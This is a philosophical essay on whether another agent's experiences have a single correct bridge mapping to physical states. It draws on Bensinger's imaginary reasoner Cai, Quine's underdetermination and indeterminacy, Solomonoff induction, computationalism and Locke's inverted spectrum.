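# Whether another agent's experiences have a single correct mapping to the physical world

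## What a bridge mapping is, and what is asked about other agents

A bridge mapping, or bridge for short, is a rule that assigns experiences to physical states or processes. It is also called a phenomenological bridge, phenomenal bridge or bridge hypothesis. "When these neurons fire, this person sees blue" is a small part of one. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on the physical world needs to explain how, and a bridge states that explanation as a rule.

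An agent that has experiences has first-person access to them, so it can check a proposed bridge against them. If the bridge implies that the agent is seeing blue when it is seeing green, the bridge is wrong. An outsider has only third-person access, and can watch the agent, listen to its reports, take it apart and describe its physics. The questions are whether such evidence, or anything else, makes one bridge the correct one for another agent, and what follows if several bridges fit equally well but imply different experiences.

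### Cai and its two hypotheses

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), written up from ideas that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted on Facebook, gives a small worked example. It opens a series on how to build a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about, which Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020) describes as an open problem in AI.

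In the example, an imaginary agent called Cai receives colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y yellow and M magenta. Cai assumes it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles whose states change from moment to moment under fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, each tile is black, white or gray, and Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. Diagonal neighbours have no effect on each other, so only four tiles can act on Cai directly. Cai reads each group of colours as coming from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

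Hypothesis A has a simple bridge mapping, in which black corresponds to cyan, white to yellow, and gray to magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the other turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps those three pairings but adds an exception to the bridge: a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. This exception reduces the physics to a single law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades.

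Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. The table shows the top and middle rows of the grid under each hypothesis, for the four groups and one step further, with w for white, b for black and g for gray. It omits the bottom row, which stays black. Under Hypothesis B, a gray tile that touches two white tiles swaps with both.

| Moment | Colours Cai sees | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
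| 1 | CYYM | w w w / w b g | w w w / w b g |
| 2 | CYYY | w w g / w b w | w w g / w b w |
| 3 | CYCM | w b w / w b g | w g w / w b g |
| 4 (now) | CYYY | w w g / w b w | g w g / w b w |
| 5 (next) | CYCM if A, CMCM if B | w b w / w b g | w g w / g b g |

The two histories diverge at the third moment, when Cai saw cyan in the north. Under A, the northern tile had turned black, while under B it was gray and only looked cyan. The gray tile then produces another gray tile in the upper-left corner, next to Cai's western neighbour. One moment later, Cai sees yellow in the west if A is right and magenta if B is, so Cai can find out which is right by waiting.

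Until then it has to weigh a simple bridge with complicated laws against simple laws with a complicated bridge. Bensinger thinks it may be impossible to rule out either hypothesis without more information, and his main point is that the trade exists and that a reasoner can abuse it in both directions. Let the bridge grow without limit and any physics will do: the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Insist on the simplest possible bridge and the physical world shrinks into a copy of one's own mind, full of objects shaped exactly like one's mental states. (Whether simplicity could also pick out a bridge for somebody else is a further question.)

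One commenter under the post objected that bridges are dispensable, because Cai could write either hypothesis as a program that only predicts its next colours. The program would make the same predictions without representing any tiles, so it would need no bridge. On this view, the split into world and bridge is only a convenient format. That seems right for an agent that cares only about its own next experience. But a program that outputs only Cai's future colours doesn't describe what anyone else experiences, so the objection doesn't answer the question about other agents.

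### Two senses of "experience"

None of this requires Cai to be conscious, and Bensinger writes in a footnote that he does not assume his artificial reasoners are particularly conscious. "Cai believes" means that Cai weighs predictions and selects actions as though it believed. Bensinger uses "experiential data" for internally evident facts that an agent compares with its hypotheses and uses to revise them. Colours are one example, and an inner sense of how much memory the agent's computer is using would be another.

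"Experience" can also mean what it is like to be the agent at that moment, such as how cyan looks or how a burn hurts. An agent can have an experience in the earlier sense without having one in this sense. People respond to information that never reaches their awareness, and in the comments Bensinger allows that an agent's representations can be unconscious. But he does notIexclude felt experience entirely, since in the same comments he describes the hard problem of consciousness, which asks why physical processing comes with any felt experience, as a problem about bridge hypotheses.

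For an outsider, the two senses pose very different tasks. Finding out what data an agent updates on is an engineering task. In the sequel, *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), Cai has one sensor on its left side and one motor on its right, and learns to match the sensor region of its body to its perceptions and the motor region to its decisions. Bensinger also translates the colours into bits, with 01 for cyan, 10 for magenta and 11 for yellow. An engineer with a full wiring diagram could trace 01 from the sensor to the place where it changes Cai's predictions. She could still ask afterwards whether there is anything it is like for Cai when 01 arrives, and if so, whether it is like seeing cyan.

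The dispute over the correct bridge for another agent is about "experience" in that sense, so from here on I assume that Cai really sees colours.

### From Cai's seat to the observer's

Suppose the state of each neighbouring tile determines which colour Cai sees on that side, and different states give different colours. Three colours can then pair with three tile states in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, each of which is a candidate bridge.

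If the grid is as Hypothesis A now has it, with black to the south and white to the west, north and east, Cai can rule out five of the six bridges at once. Cai sees CYYY. A bridge that pairs black with yellow and white with cyan implies YCCC, and one that pairs black with magenta and white with yellow implies MYYY. Only the bridge that pairs black with cyan, white with yellow and gray with magenta implies CYYY.

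Now put an observer beside the grid. She sees every tile, knows every law and hears what Cai puts out. Say that Cai sounds a high tone for a black tile, a middle tone for a white one and a low tone for a gray one, and write *g* for the function from tile states to tones. Let *b* be any of the six bridges, a function from tile states to colours. The observer can always suppose that Cai turns colours into tones by the rule

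*h* = *g* ∘ *b*⁻¹,

which means: go back from the colour to the tile state that *b* pairs with it, then on to the tone for that state. For every tile state *t* it follows that *h*(*b*(*t*)) = *g*(*t*). Each of the six bridges therefore comes with a story about Cai's inner workings that yields exactly the tones she hears. If Cai pronounces the word "cyan" in place of the high tone, the word is one more output and the algebra does not change.

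Looking inside Cai doesn't help the observer much, because the same argument applies to the voltages there as to the tile states. This is a simple version of the old puzzle about swapped colours. Real colours, unlike three bare labels, are more or less similar to one another, and these similarities may rule out some of the swaps.

Six is also a low count because it assumes that different states give different colours. Without that assumption, there are 3³ = 27 bridges. Bensinger also wants bridges that can represent the absence of experience, because an agent should be able to predict that an anvil falling on its head would end its experience of colours. If "nothing" is a fourth possible value, there are 4³ = 64 bridges, including the one on which Cai sounds its tones but experiences nothing.

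Cai's advantage over the observer is also limited, because Cai never sees the tiles and has to infer them from the colours. That is why the example had to hold the grid fixed. If Cai swaps the words "black" and "white" throughout its laws and its bridge, the new hypothesis fits the colours as well as the old one did, but the swap only renames the tiles.

### What "no single correct bridge" can mean

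The claim that there is no single correct bridge mapping for Cai is ambiguous, and switching between its meanings causes a lot of confusion.

It can mean underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several bridges, though one of them may be correct. For example, Cai does see cyan when the tile is black, but the observer cannot find that out.

The claim that there is no single correct mapping can mean that the mapping is indeterminate, so no fact makes one bridge correct and its rivals wrong. Suppose that seeing cyan, for an agent like Cai, were nothing more than being in one of three states it can tell apart. Then the question of whether that state was "really" cyan or "really" yellow would have no answer.

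Or it can mean relabelling, which changes the names or encoding but leaves the experiences the same. Suppose one engineer writes cyan as 01 and yellow as 11, and another swaps the two codes. Their manuals contradict each other, but Cai's experiences are the same under both.

The line between underdetermination and indeterminacy comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states it carefully. Take two accounts of some matter that contradict each other and are compatible with all the same possible evidence. If a fact nevertheless decides between them, the choice is merely underdetermined. If there is no such fact, it is indeterminate. (The paper adds that one of the two accounts is true even in the indeterminate case, and concedes that many will find this absurd. Nothing about bridges turns on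 it.)

Quine treated rival theories in natural science as cases of underdetermination. Two physicists might attribute different geometries to space and compensate with different claims about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. No measurement could distinguish the two theories, but Quine held that there is a fact about which is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* retells Quine's famous case, in which a linguist can translate a foreign sentence as "There's a rabbit", "Rabbithood is manifesting itself there" or "There are undetached rabbit parts". With suitable adjustments elsewhere, each version fits everything the speakers do and are disposed to do. Asking the speakers which they mean doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate their answer too. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which translation is correct. He was surest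 of this for what the parts of a sentence refer to, where he thought the proof was trivial. He came to call the stronger claim, that correct translations could differ in the import of whole sentences, a conjecture.

Cai's observer resembles the linguist in that she adjusts one part of her account to make up for a change in another, and asking Cai doesn't help her. But this resemblance alone doesn't show that her choice among bridges is indeterminate. By Quine's test, a fact decides between two accounts only if the actual distribution of fundamental physical states rules one of them out. The six bridges all assume the same tiles, laws and tones. If all facts are physical facts, and those facts do not settle which colour goes with which state, then the choice is indeterminate by Quine's test.

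There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One can hold that seeing cyan is being in a certain physical state, a kind of bridge that Bensinger explicitly allows. Then only one of the six bridges is compatible with the physical facts, whether or not anybody can tell which. Or one can hold that facts about experience are additional to the facts that present physics describes. Quine's framework allows even this, because if minds separate from matter existed, physics would have to include them, and the choice among bridges would again be merely underdetermined. So whether the test classes the choice as merely underdetermined depends on what one already takes the facts about experience to be.

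Quine's best-known statement of his physicalism does not rule out any of the six bridges either. He held that nothing happens in the world, "not the flicker of a thought", without some redistribution of microphysical states. All six meet this condition, since on each of them Cai's colours change only if a tile changes.

*Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) reconstructs Quine's separate test for relabelling. If we exchange the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory, the new text contradicts the old one, since some claims about "electrons" are affirmed in one and denied in the other. Quine agreed with the layman, who would call them one theory in two wordings. By his criterion, two formulations express the same theory if they fit the same observations and some reinterpretation of their predicates turns one into a logical equivalent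 of the other. Cai's exchange of "black" and "white" easily meets this criterion.

If "cyan" is only the observer's label for whatever Cai experiences when the tile is black, swapping "cyan" and "yellow" in her bridge is just relabelling. If "cyan" means the experience she herself has when looking at a cyan patch, the swap changes what she claims Cai's experiences are like. The swap looks the same on paper in both cases, so anyone counting rival bridges first has to say what gives the experience words their meaning.

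The evidence the bridges are supposed to fit also matters. Adeel mentions the philosopher Philip Kitcher's distinction between transient underdetermination, which is relative to the evidence now in hand, and permanent underdetermination, which is relative to all the evidence scientists could ever get. Cai's uncertainty between Hypotheses A and B is transient, because the fifth group of colours ends it. The observer's uncertainty among the six bridges looks permanent, because the algebra covers every tone Cai will ever sound.

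### One rule for everyone, or one for each agent

So far each bridge has been a rule for Cai alone. A universal bridge is a single rule that applies to every agent. The difference matters for arguing from one's own case, because if each agent has a separate bridge, finding its own gives Cai no information about any other agent. With a universal bridge, whatever Cai rules out for itself it also rules out for all agents built the same way.

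It works less well for agents built differently. Suppose that in Cai, a black tile produces a low voltage, which sets off the high tone and feeds into Cai's predictions in a certain way, while a high voltage plays the corresponding role for white. A second agent, Dai, has the two voltages reversed and everything downstream adjusted to match, so a black tile produces a high voltage, which sets off the high tone.

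Philosophers distinguish a state's functional role from its realiser. The role is defined by the state's causes, its effects and its relations to other states, and the realiser is the physical state that fills that role in a particular system. Cai and Dai each have a state that is set off by black and sets off the high tone, but its realiser differs between them. One universal bridge maps a low voltage to cyan and a high voltage to yellow in any agent. Another maps whatever fills this role to cyan. Both are correct about Cai, whose first-person access confirms them, but they disagree about Dai. In front of a black tile, Dai sees yellow according to the first and cyan according to the second. Dai could tell which colour it sees, but if it tried to report the answer, Cai would hear the same high tone either way.

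So an agent can test a universal bridge only on its own case. The existence of a universal bridge is an assumption, and physicalism does not guarantee it. Quine, for example, identified each particular act of thinking about a theorem with the thinker's physical state at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he did not claim those states have anything in common from one occasion to the next. A physicalist like Quine can accept that every experience is physical and still have no general rule to apply to a new agent.

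Computationalism is the view that what a system experiences depends only on the computations it carries out. This gives the role-based bridge a precise form. Cai and Dai carry out the same computation, and their voltages are just two ways of writing the same symbols, so a computationalist concludes that they see the same colours. But a computation is an abstract pattern, so the view also needs an account of when a physical system carries one out. Philosophers call this relation implementation, and if it is defined too loosely, a single object will count as carrying out a great many computations at once.

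Another comment under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates that worry with a rock, an example from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Under a sufficiently bizarre encoding, the states of the rock's atoms represent the computation of an agent that believes it is the rock. We do not normally think that breaking rocks harms anyone. The commenter could find no principled reason to dismiss the rock agent just because its encoding is unnatural, and proposed a test: an object embodies an agent only if that agent, reasoning from its own data as we do, would arrive at the bridge that places it in that object. An encoding tailored to the agent's existing data should fail at its next experience.

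The test constrains an agent that must commit to a bridge before its next experience. It constrains an outsider much less, because the outsider can wait until the rock's history is over and then fit an encoding to all of it.

The rock example also shows why this question bears on moral status, that is, on whether a being's interests count for its own sake. Most people think it matters a great deal whether something can suffer. If one bridge implies that a system is in pain and another, equally supported, implies that it feels nothing, the choice between them affects what we may do to it. Under underdetermination, we might be hurting someone without being able to tell, so it makes sense to take precautions in proportion to the risk. If the matter is indeterminate, there is no hidden pain to discover, and we have to decide how to treat the system without a fact about its experience to settle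 the question. We can stop worrying about which bridge to use only if the bridges differ by relabelling.

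## Whether simplicity selects one bridge for everyone

Cai, the agent in the cellular automaton, had to weigh simple laws against a simple bridge without a common measure. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction invented by Ray Solomonoff, provides one. It measures the complexity of a whole hypothesis, laws and bridge together, by the length of a computer program. If program length can favour one bridge for the reasoner, perhaps it can also favour one for everyone else.

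### How Solomonoff induction weighs a hypothesis

A string of bits (zeros and ones) can represent a reasoner's observations. If a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, is fed coin flips, a particular program that is *n* bits long comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability is the program's weight before any evidence comes in, so a 20-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 23-bit program.

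The weight of a string of observations *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with *x*. Short programs dominate the sum. *Summary of UDASSA*, a brief account of how to apply this weighting to the question of which observer one is, puts the weight of a string at roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of its shortest program. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is

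*M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*),

where *x*1 is the string *x* with a 1 added at the end.

As observations arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match them. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, so if two programs always give the same output, no observation will change the initial odds between them.

### Physics, bridge and pointer

A program that only simulated the universe would output the whole universe, but any observer sees only part of it. In an online discussion in 2012, a commenter imagined a robot that applies Solomonoff induction to the input from its camera. The code that simulates physics need not contain any reference to the camera, so the program needs more code to extract the camera's picture from the simulated world. The commenter compared this extra code to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls psychophysical laws, which connect physical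 states with experiences.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) divides the extra code in two. (SI is Solomonoff induction.) The post is its author's reconstruction of an argument that a writer known as cube_flipper made in a talk. In this reconstruction, a model of the world has three parts:

- a complete physics;
- a bridge, which takes any region of space-time and returns what it is like to be that region;
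- a pointer to the region that the reasoner occupies.

The program is roughly as long as its three parts combined. The bridge is the same code whichever person the pointer picks out, but the pointer differs from person to person. The pointer needs at least 33 bits to single out one of eight billion people, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

### An argument against computationalism

The talk's target was computationalism. Its rivals, in this argument, are theories that identify experience with some specific and fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. The post calls these theories "physicalist", which is narrower than the usual sense, in which a physicalist holds only that all facts are physical. To avoid confusion, call a bridge that reads experience straight off such a phenomenon a physical bridge, and one that reads it off computations a computational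 bridge. The argument has five premises:

1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard of rational belief.
2. In practice, we should model the world as physics, a bridge and a pointer.
3. Computational bridges are complex compared with physical ones.
4. Physical bridges fit the data of experience at least as well as computational ones.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same thing as our theory of these bridges.

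It follows that we should prefer the physical theories. The post's author leans towards computationalism, finds this conclusion hard to accept and examines the premises for a way to avoid it.

Choosing a different standard of rationality does little to avoid the argument, which needs little more than a preference for simpler theories, and that preference is hard to give up. The author prefers Garrabrant induction, which is better suited to reasoners with limited computing power and makes more use of specialist theories for particular topics. The author also argues that Solomonoff induction applies the same measure of simplicity to the whole program, so anyone who requires physics to be simple but exempts a theory about who one is needs to give a different account of rational belief.

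The three-part model assumes, first, that physics can be separated from the reasoner's place in it. The program that compresses the data best might mix the two, though the author expects that someone who analyzed its code would still find the division. Second, the model assumes that the reasoner's place can be separated into a location and a function that gives the experience at any location. Solomonoff induction doesn't require this, since a single function could take the simulated world as input and output this one reasoner's observations. Splitting it this way assumes that other places can contain experiences and that the same function gives them, much as a law of physics holds everywhere. The author traces this assumption to realism about other people's experiences. It is a large concession, because it builds a universal bridge into the form of the model before any program lengths are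 compared.

The third premise depends on the layers beneath a program. On an ordinary computer, a program in a high-level language runs on top of a low-level language, machine code, logic gates and electrical components. Computationalists hold that the number of layers makes no difference to the experience, but a bridge that has to decode every layer gets longer with each one. The author suspects that a short general definition of implementation exists and would remove the need to decode the layers one by one. But nobody has produced a definition that settles the matter, and the author admits to "flatly denying" the premise without one. A simple definition could also be uncomputable, in which case no program could contain it and its length would count as infinite. Even if the definition were short and computable, a bridge that skips the decoding might still be simpler.

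One commenter under the post argued the opposite. If a person kept moving to new kinds of hardware while the computation stayed the same, the physical bridge would need a new clause for each kind, while the computational bridge would need none. The author sympathises, but a defender of physical bridges will reply that the experience changes with the hardware, so there is no constant experience for those clauses to explain.

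The same disagreement prevents a test of the fourth premise. Suppose surgeons changed a brain's electromagnetic field but not its computations. The author expects that the patient would notice nothing. cube_flipper, as the author understands the position, expects the experience to change. If the patient reported no change, a defender of the physical bridge could say that the operation had impaired the patient's memory or judgement of the experience.

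The fifth premise extends the argument from oneself to others. It matters most for another agent's bridge but gets the least defence of the five. Without it, a reasoner who accepts the first four gets a physical bridge only for her own case. The premise rules out solipsism and hybrids such as "physicalism for me, but computationalism for everyone else". An earlier version held that if each of us should think our own experience works in a certain way, we should also think that each other's does. The author has no objection to the premise but suspects that more is hidden in it, and doesn't investigate further.

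### Swapping 1 and 0 in another person

According to the post's first footnote, cube_flipper considers computational bridges arbitrary as well as long. For example, a given signal in a brain could be counted as a 1 or a 0. In one's own case, experience determines which, as the following example shows.

Ana watches a lamp that flashes red, green, red, red. She writes red as 1 and green as 0, so her data are 1011. As she watches, a cell in her brain goes high, low, high, high. A bridge that maps high to 1 and low to 0 outputs 1011, which matches her data. The swapped bridge outputs 0100 and fails at the first bit. If Ana had written red as 0 and green as 1, her data would have been 0100 and the swapped bridge would have matched instead. That is only a relabelling, because high goes with red either way. Ana can choose either code, but once she has chosen, her experience determines which of the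 two bridges fits.

Ben sits beside her. The corresponding cell in his brain goes high, low, high, high, and he says "red, green, red, red". Ana's bridge, applied to Ben, gives 1011, which would mean he sees what she sees. The swapped bridge gives 0100, which would mean he sees green, red, green, green. Ana has no record of Ben's experience to compare with either output, and his words fit both, just as Cai's tones fitted all six bridges. She could conclude, as the footnote puts it, that Ben swaps 1 and 0 compared with her interpretation, so she need not assume that he sees red when he says "red".

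The footnote also mentions recodings other than exchanging 1 and 0, such as ones in which 110 becomes 000. Cai's three colours allowed six pairings, but if experiences come in three-bit codes, there are eight codes and therefore 8! = 40,320 pairings.

According to the footnote, physical theories are supposed to avoid this problem because they pair a specific configuration of the electromagnetic field with the experience of red universally. But this argument depends entirely on universality, which a computationalist can also claim by saying that whatever computational state goes with red in Ana goes with red in everyone. Without universality, a physical bridge is as arbitrary as any other, since one could pair the configuration with red in Ana and with green in Ben. Computationalism has a special difficulty only if exchanging the 1s and 0s throughout a computation leaves the abstract computation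 unchanged. In that case, a universal computational rule provides no way to distinguish the two signals.

The argument also assumes that Ana's experience can be encoded in bits, which is open to some doubt. A commenter pointed out that the two camps might encode it differently. Someone who believes in a physical bridge might include details of the field that a computationalist would leave out as noise, so the two would be explaining different data.

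### What an exception costs

A preference for short programs might select the same bridge for everyone. Suppose two hypotheses share the same physics and the same pointer to Ana. In the first, high goes with red in everyone. The second adds an exception, so that high goes with red in Ana but green in everyone else. If the exception takes *k* extra bits, the odds start at 2ᵏ to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, or about a million to one when *k* is 20.

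Ana then spends her life watching other people, questioning them and scanning their brains. Everything she learns reaches her as her own experience, and both programs predict it equally well. By Bayes' rule,

later odds = 2ᵏ × (probability of her data under the first) / (probability of her data under the second) = 2ᵏ × 1.

The million to one at the end is the million to one she started with.

The exception may also add little to the program's length. The program already contains a pointer to Ana, so it only has to check whether a location is hers and, if not, swap the colours. Making Ben the exception instead would require a pointer to him as well, which adds at least 33 bits and reduces the hypothesis's weight by a further factor of more than eight billion. Program length therefore counts much more heavily against a single stranger being different than against Ana being different from everybody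 else. The "physicalism for me" hybrid is longer still, because it has to contain both bridges in full.

These penalties may not measure anything about Ben. To produce Ana's data, the program applies the bridge only at Ana's location, so the clause about other people never runs. Programmers call this dead code. In Solomonoff induction, dead code makes the program longer and so lowers its weight, whether or not what it expresses is true. Adding a remark that Paris is in France would have the same effect. The million-to-one penalty is evidence about Ben only if we already read the bridge as a claim about everyone.

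### Two rules without exceptions

Even if we read it that way and rule out exceptions, universal bridges can agree about one agent and disagree about others, as the two bridges for Cai and Dai did.

Suppose a colour cell in Ana's brain fires 40 times a second when she looks at a red lamp and 20 times a second when she looks at a green one. In everyone else, the corresponding cell fires at half those rates. The threshold rule and the ranking rule both assign colours without referring to Ana. The threshold rule assigns red to any rate above 30 and green to any rate below 30. The ranking rule assigns red to the faster of a cell's two usual rates and green to the slower.

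| | Rate for the red lamp, then the green | Experience by the threshold rule | Experience by the ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40, then 20 | red, then green | red, then green |
| Everyone else | 20, then 10 | green, then green | red, then green |

Under the threshold rule, Ana lives among people who see green whichever lamp is on. They still say "red" in front of the red lamp, because the change in the cell's rate drives their speech as before. Nothing Ana has experienced so far counts against the rule.

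The ban on exceptions gives no reason to prefer the ranking rule, though most people would pick it and may be right. That leaves only the lengths of the two rules to decide between them. The threshold rule has to store a number and compare a rate with it, while the ranking rule has to look through a cell's history for its two usual rates. If the threshold rule were six bits shorter, Solomonoff induction would favour it by 64 to 1, and Ana would have to believe that everyone else sees green all the time.

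Ana might do better with an experiment on herself. If she slowed her own cell to half speed and still saw red in front of the red lamp, she could drop the threshold rule for herself and, given universality, for others too. Such experiments are valuable, and one commenter under *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* hopes that precise brain stimulation, combined with people's reports, could bring us close to certainty about a theory of consciousness. But these experiments can't decide between rules that agree about every state Ana has been in and differ only about brains she has never had. Her trust in the result also depends on her memory, which the experiment might have altered.

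### Is there a fact about other people at all?

A sceptic can object to an earlier step, which is treating the bridge as a claim about everyone. This objection appears in the comments on the post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*. The post's author assumes that for any physical process there is an objective fact about whether it has an experience and which one, and that a correct theory would map the physical properties to that experience.

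One commenter accepted this for one's own consciousness but asked how anyone could have learned that it generalises. A reasoner who uses Solomonoff induction may start from her own experience and look for hypotheses that would produce it, such as an external world with some bridging laws, but nothing forces her to extend these laws to other humans. The commenter's claim was that "there just isn't a truth of the matter that needs to be answered", not that other people are zombies. The commenter attributed "schmonsciousness" to other people instead of consciousness, meaning the property we infer from their behaviour and anatomy. The two properties might turn out to be roughly the same. We could also say that schmonscious people count morally without assuming that they are conscious.

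Another commenter replied that a universe in which only you are conscious is more complex than one in which everyone is, so Solomonoff induction favours consciousness for everyone. When challenged, the commenter added that the bridging laws may follow logically from the definition of the physical universe. In that case, they add nothing to the length of the program and hold for everyone by default, since it is hard to see how logically necessary laws could differ from person to person.

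The sceptic is right about the method. A program that generates Ana's data doesn't have to apply the bridge to Ben, so she is free to extend it to him or not. But it is a long way from there to the absence of any truth about Ben. A program that deleted every electron once it had passed beyond the observable universe would also predict Ana's data perfectly, and few people conclude that there is no fact about whether those electrons still exist. (The cases differ in one way that helps the sceptic. The usual simulation of physics goes on computing the distant electrons, whereas nothing in Ana's program computes what Ben sees.)

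A worse problem for the sceptic is that more than one person can accept the comment's conclusion that you are conscious and the others are schmonscious. If Ana and Ben each accept it, and both are right about themselves, then there is a fact about Ben's experience that Ana's theory leaves out. To avoid this, the sceptic would have to hold that facts about experience exist only relative to a reasoner, so that "Ben is conscious" is true for Ben and neither true nor false for Ana. That view is coherent, but it doesn't follow from Solomonoff induction, and the comment establishes only underdetermination.

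Schmonsciousness doesn't determine which colours Ben experiences either. His behaviour and anatomy are the same whether the red lamp looks red or green to him, so his schmonsciousness is the same too. We may be able to use the concept to decide who counts morally, as long as we don't also need to know what those beings feel.

The other commenter's first reply is the argument that exceptions add complexity. If Ana is willing to read the dead code as a claim, this argument gives her a reason to prefer one rule for everyone. It gives her no reason to prefer the ranking rule to the threshold rule.

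The second, more ambitious reply is that one bridge follows from physics, which would make its rivals contradictions and end the search. But if Ana doesn't know which bridge follows, she can't find out by comparing description lengths. Whether it is the ranking rule or the threshold rule, the rule that follows adds nothing to the description of physics, so the description is the same in both cases. The commenter comes close to granting this by noting that Solomonoff induction would find the same program if consciousness were an illusion, and that the difference lies in what we take the program to imply.

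A theorem adds nothing to the axioms it follows from, but a program that prints Ana's data needs bits to specify which of the countless consequences of physics to print, even if every bridging law is a logical truth. A commenter under the other post argued that bridging rules that follow from physical laws shouldn't be written into the program, but admitted not knowing whether they do follow.

### Which machine measures the length

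Every length so far is relative to a particular universal machine, and there are infinitely many. Programming languages differ in which operations are built in. In a language where ranking is a single instruction and numbers are awkward to write, the ranking rule is shorter than the threshold rule. In a contrived language that applies every function in swapped form to all locations except the pointer's, the uniform rule needs extra code and the exception for Ana doesn't.

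Defenders of Solomonoff induction have a good answer to this worry for ordinary predictions. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a fixed translation program, so the shortest programs for a string on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. The two machines' priors (their weightings before any evidence) therefore never differ by more than a fixed factor, and with probability 1, reasoners who start with different machines converge on the same predictions about what they will see as the data accumulate.

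The machines' predictions converge, but their conclusions about Ben need not, because the two rules for Ben predict the same data for Ana. If one machine gives the threshold rule odds of 64 to 1 and another gives the ranking rule the same odds, further shared observation will not change either ratio. The constant, which matters little for predicting the weather, therefore accounts for the whole disagreement about other minds.

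No one can use the ideal method, because no algorithm computes these priors. The standard answer is to use a computable approximation, but an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why this undermines the answer about convergence. For any computable prior, we can build a sequence of bits by working out at each step which bit the prior makes more likely, and writing down the other. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first *n* bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and the entire sequence a probability of zero. Yet the sequence is computable, so the ideal prior gives it a positive weight. Every computable approximation therefore gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between two approximations. The two are then no longer certain to converge, and there is a positive probability that shared evidence will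 drive them towards maximal disagreement.

Defenders of the method cannot rely on the ideal priors, which converge, because nobody can use them, and the usable priors may never converge. The choice of machine is therefore a lasting problem for predictions, as it already was for Ben's colours.

Requiring a natural machine, such as an everyday programming language, does not by itself solve the problem. A machine is simple in this sense if some further machine can imitate it with a short program, and one then has to justify the choice of the further machine. Some people believe in an objective simplicity that all sufficiently intelligent beings would recognise. Others treat the choice of machine as an expression of what one cares about. On the second view, a low weight for "Ben sees green" means that Ana cares less about that possibility, and is no longer an estimate of what Ben experiences.

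### Preferred or true

Some bias towards short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. A similar limit holds for any threshold, so beyond some length every program must be improbable. But this doesn't determine how the first million programs rank, so if two bridges differ in length by six bits, the longer one could still be more probable. Halving the probability for each extra bit is a further choice, which people defend as natural or as treating all strings of coin flips equally.

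Accepting that factor gives only a ranking of hypotheses, and a highly ranked hypothesis can still be false. Solomonoff induction converges on programs that predict the observations, but such a program may be wrong about everything that produces them. If the shortest program for Ana's data ran some simpler universe until creatures in it simulated our physics, she would predict her experiences perfectly and be badly mistaken about where she lives. A commenter under *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* objected to the third premise on related grounds, arguing that a bridge is part of our map of the world rather than the world itself, so its complexity shouldn't count against it.

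Using probabilities is in tension with the idea that simplicity determines what is true. When Ana gives odds of a million to one against Ben's colours being swapped, she accepts that they might be swapped, in which case she would be wrong. Her odds make sense if one bridge is correct and she can't find out which. If no bridge is correct, her odds aren't about anything, and the shorter bridge is only the more convenient convention.

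The gap remains even if a law of nature is defined as a rule in the simplest systematic description of all the facts, which would make the simplest bridge true because it is simplest. Which description is simplest depends on what the facts are. If they include Ben's experiences, a rule that gets those wrong is ruled out, however short it is. If they don't, the only experiences left to describe are Ana's, and both the threshold rule and the ranking rule fit those.

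## Swapped colours and what similarity relations leave open

In the six candidate bridges for Cai, the three colours were only labels. Human colours, however, are related to one another. Orange is more like red than like green, and purple looks as though it contains both red and blue. An observer who learns these relations from another person's behaviour can rule out every bridge that doesn't match them. The number of bridges left depends on how symmetrical the relations are.

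### Locke's violet and marigold

In his *Essay* of 1690, the English philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", since each learned the words by looking at such things, and they would tell the flowers apart equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot enter the other's body to see what appears there.

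Philosophers now call this an inverted spectrum, and their usual example swaps red with green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that in Locke's version the inversion is present from birth, both men belong to the same linguistic community, and nothing in their behaviour reveals the difference.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, checks the last feature against colour science. People with normal colour vision agree about which of two colours is more like a third. A colour space summarises these judgments by representing each colour as a point, with similar colours close together. Questions about similarity can reveal a swap only if it changes some of the distances between colours, because the swapped person will then answer some questions differently from everyone else.

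### Counting the bridges that fit

Suppose Cai reports, as a number, how different any two tiles look, and the observer takes the reports at face value. Suppose the observer also knows how different cyan, yellow and magenta are from one another. The observer then keeps only the bridges that match the reported differences.

If all three distances between the colours are equal, all six bridges fit. If cyan and magenta are 1 apart and yellow is 2 away from each of them, the tile state that Cai reports as far from the others must go with yellow. The other two states can pair with cyan and magenta in either order, so two bridges fit. If the distances are 1, 2 and 2.5, only one bridge fits.

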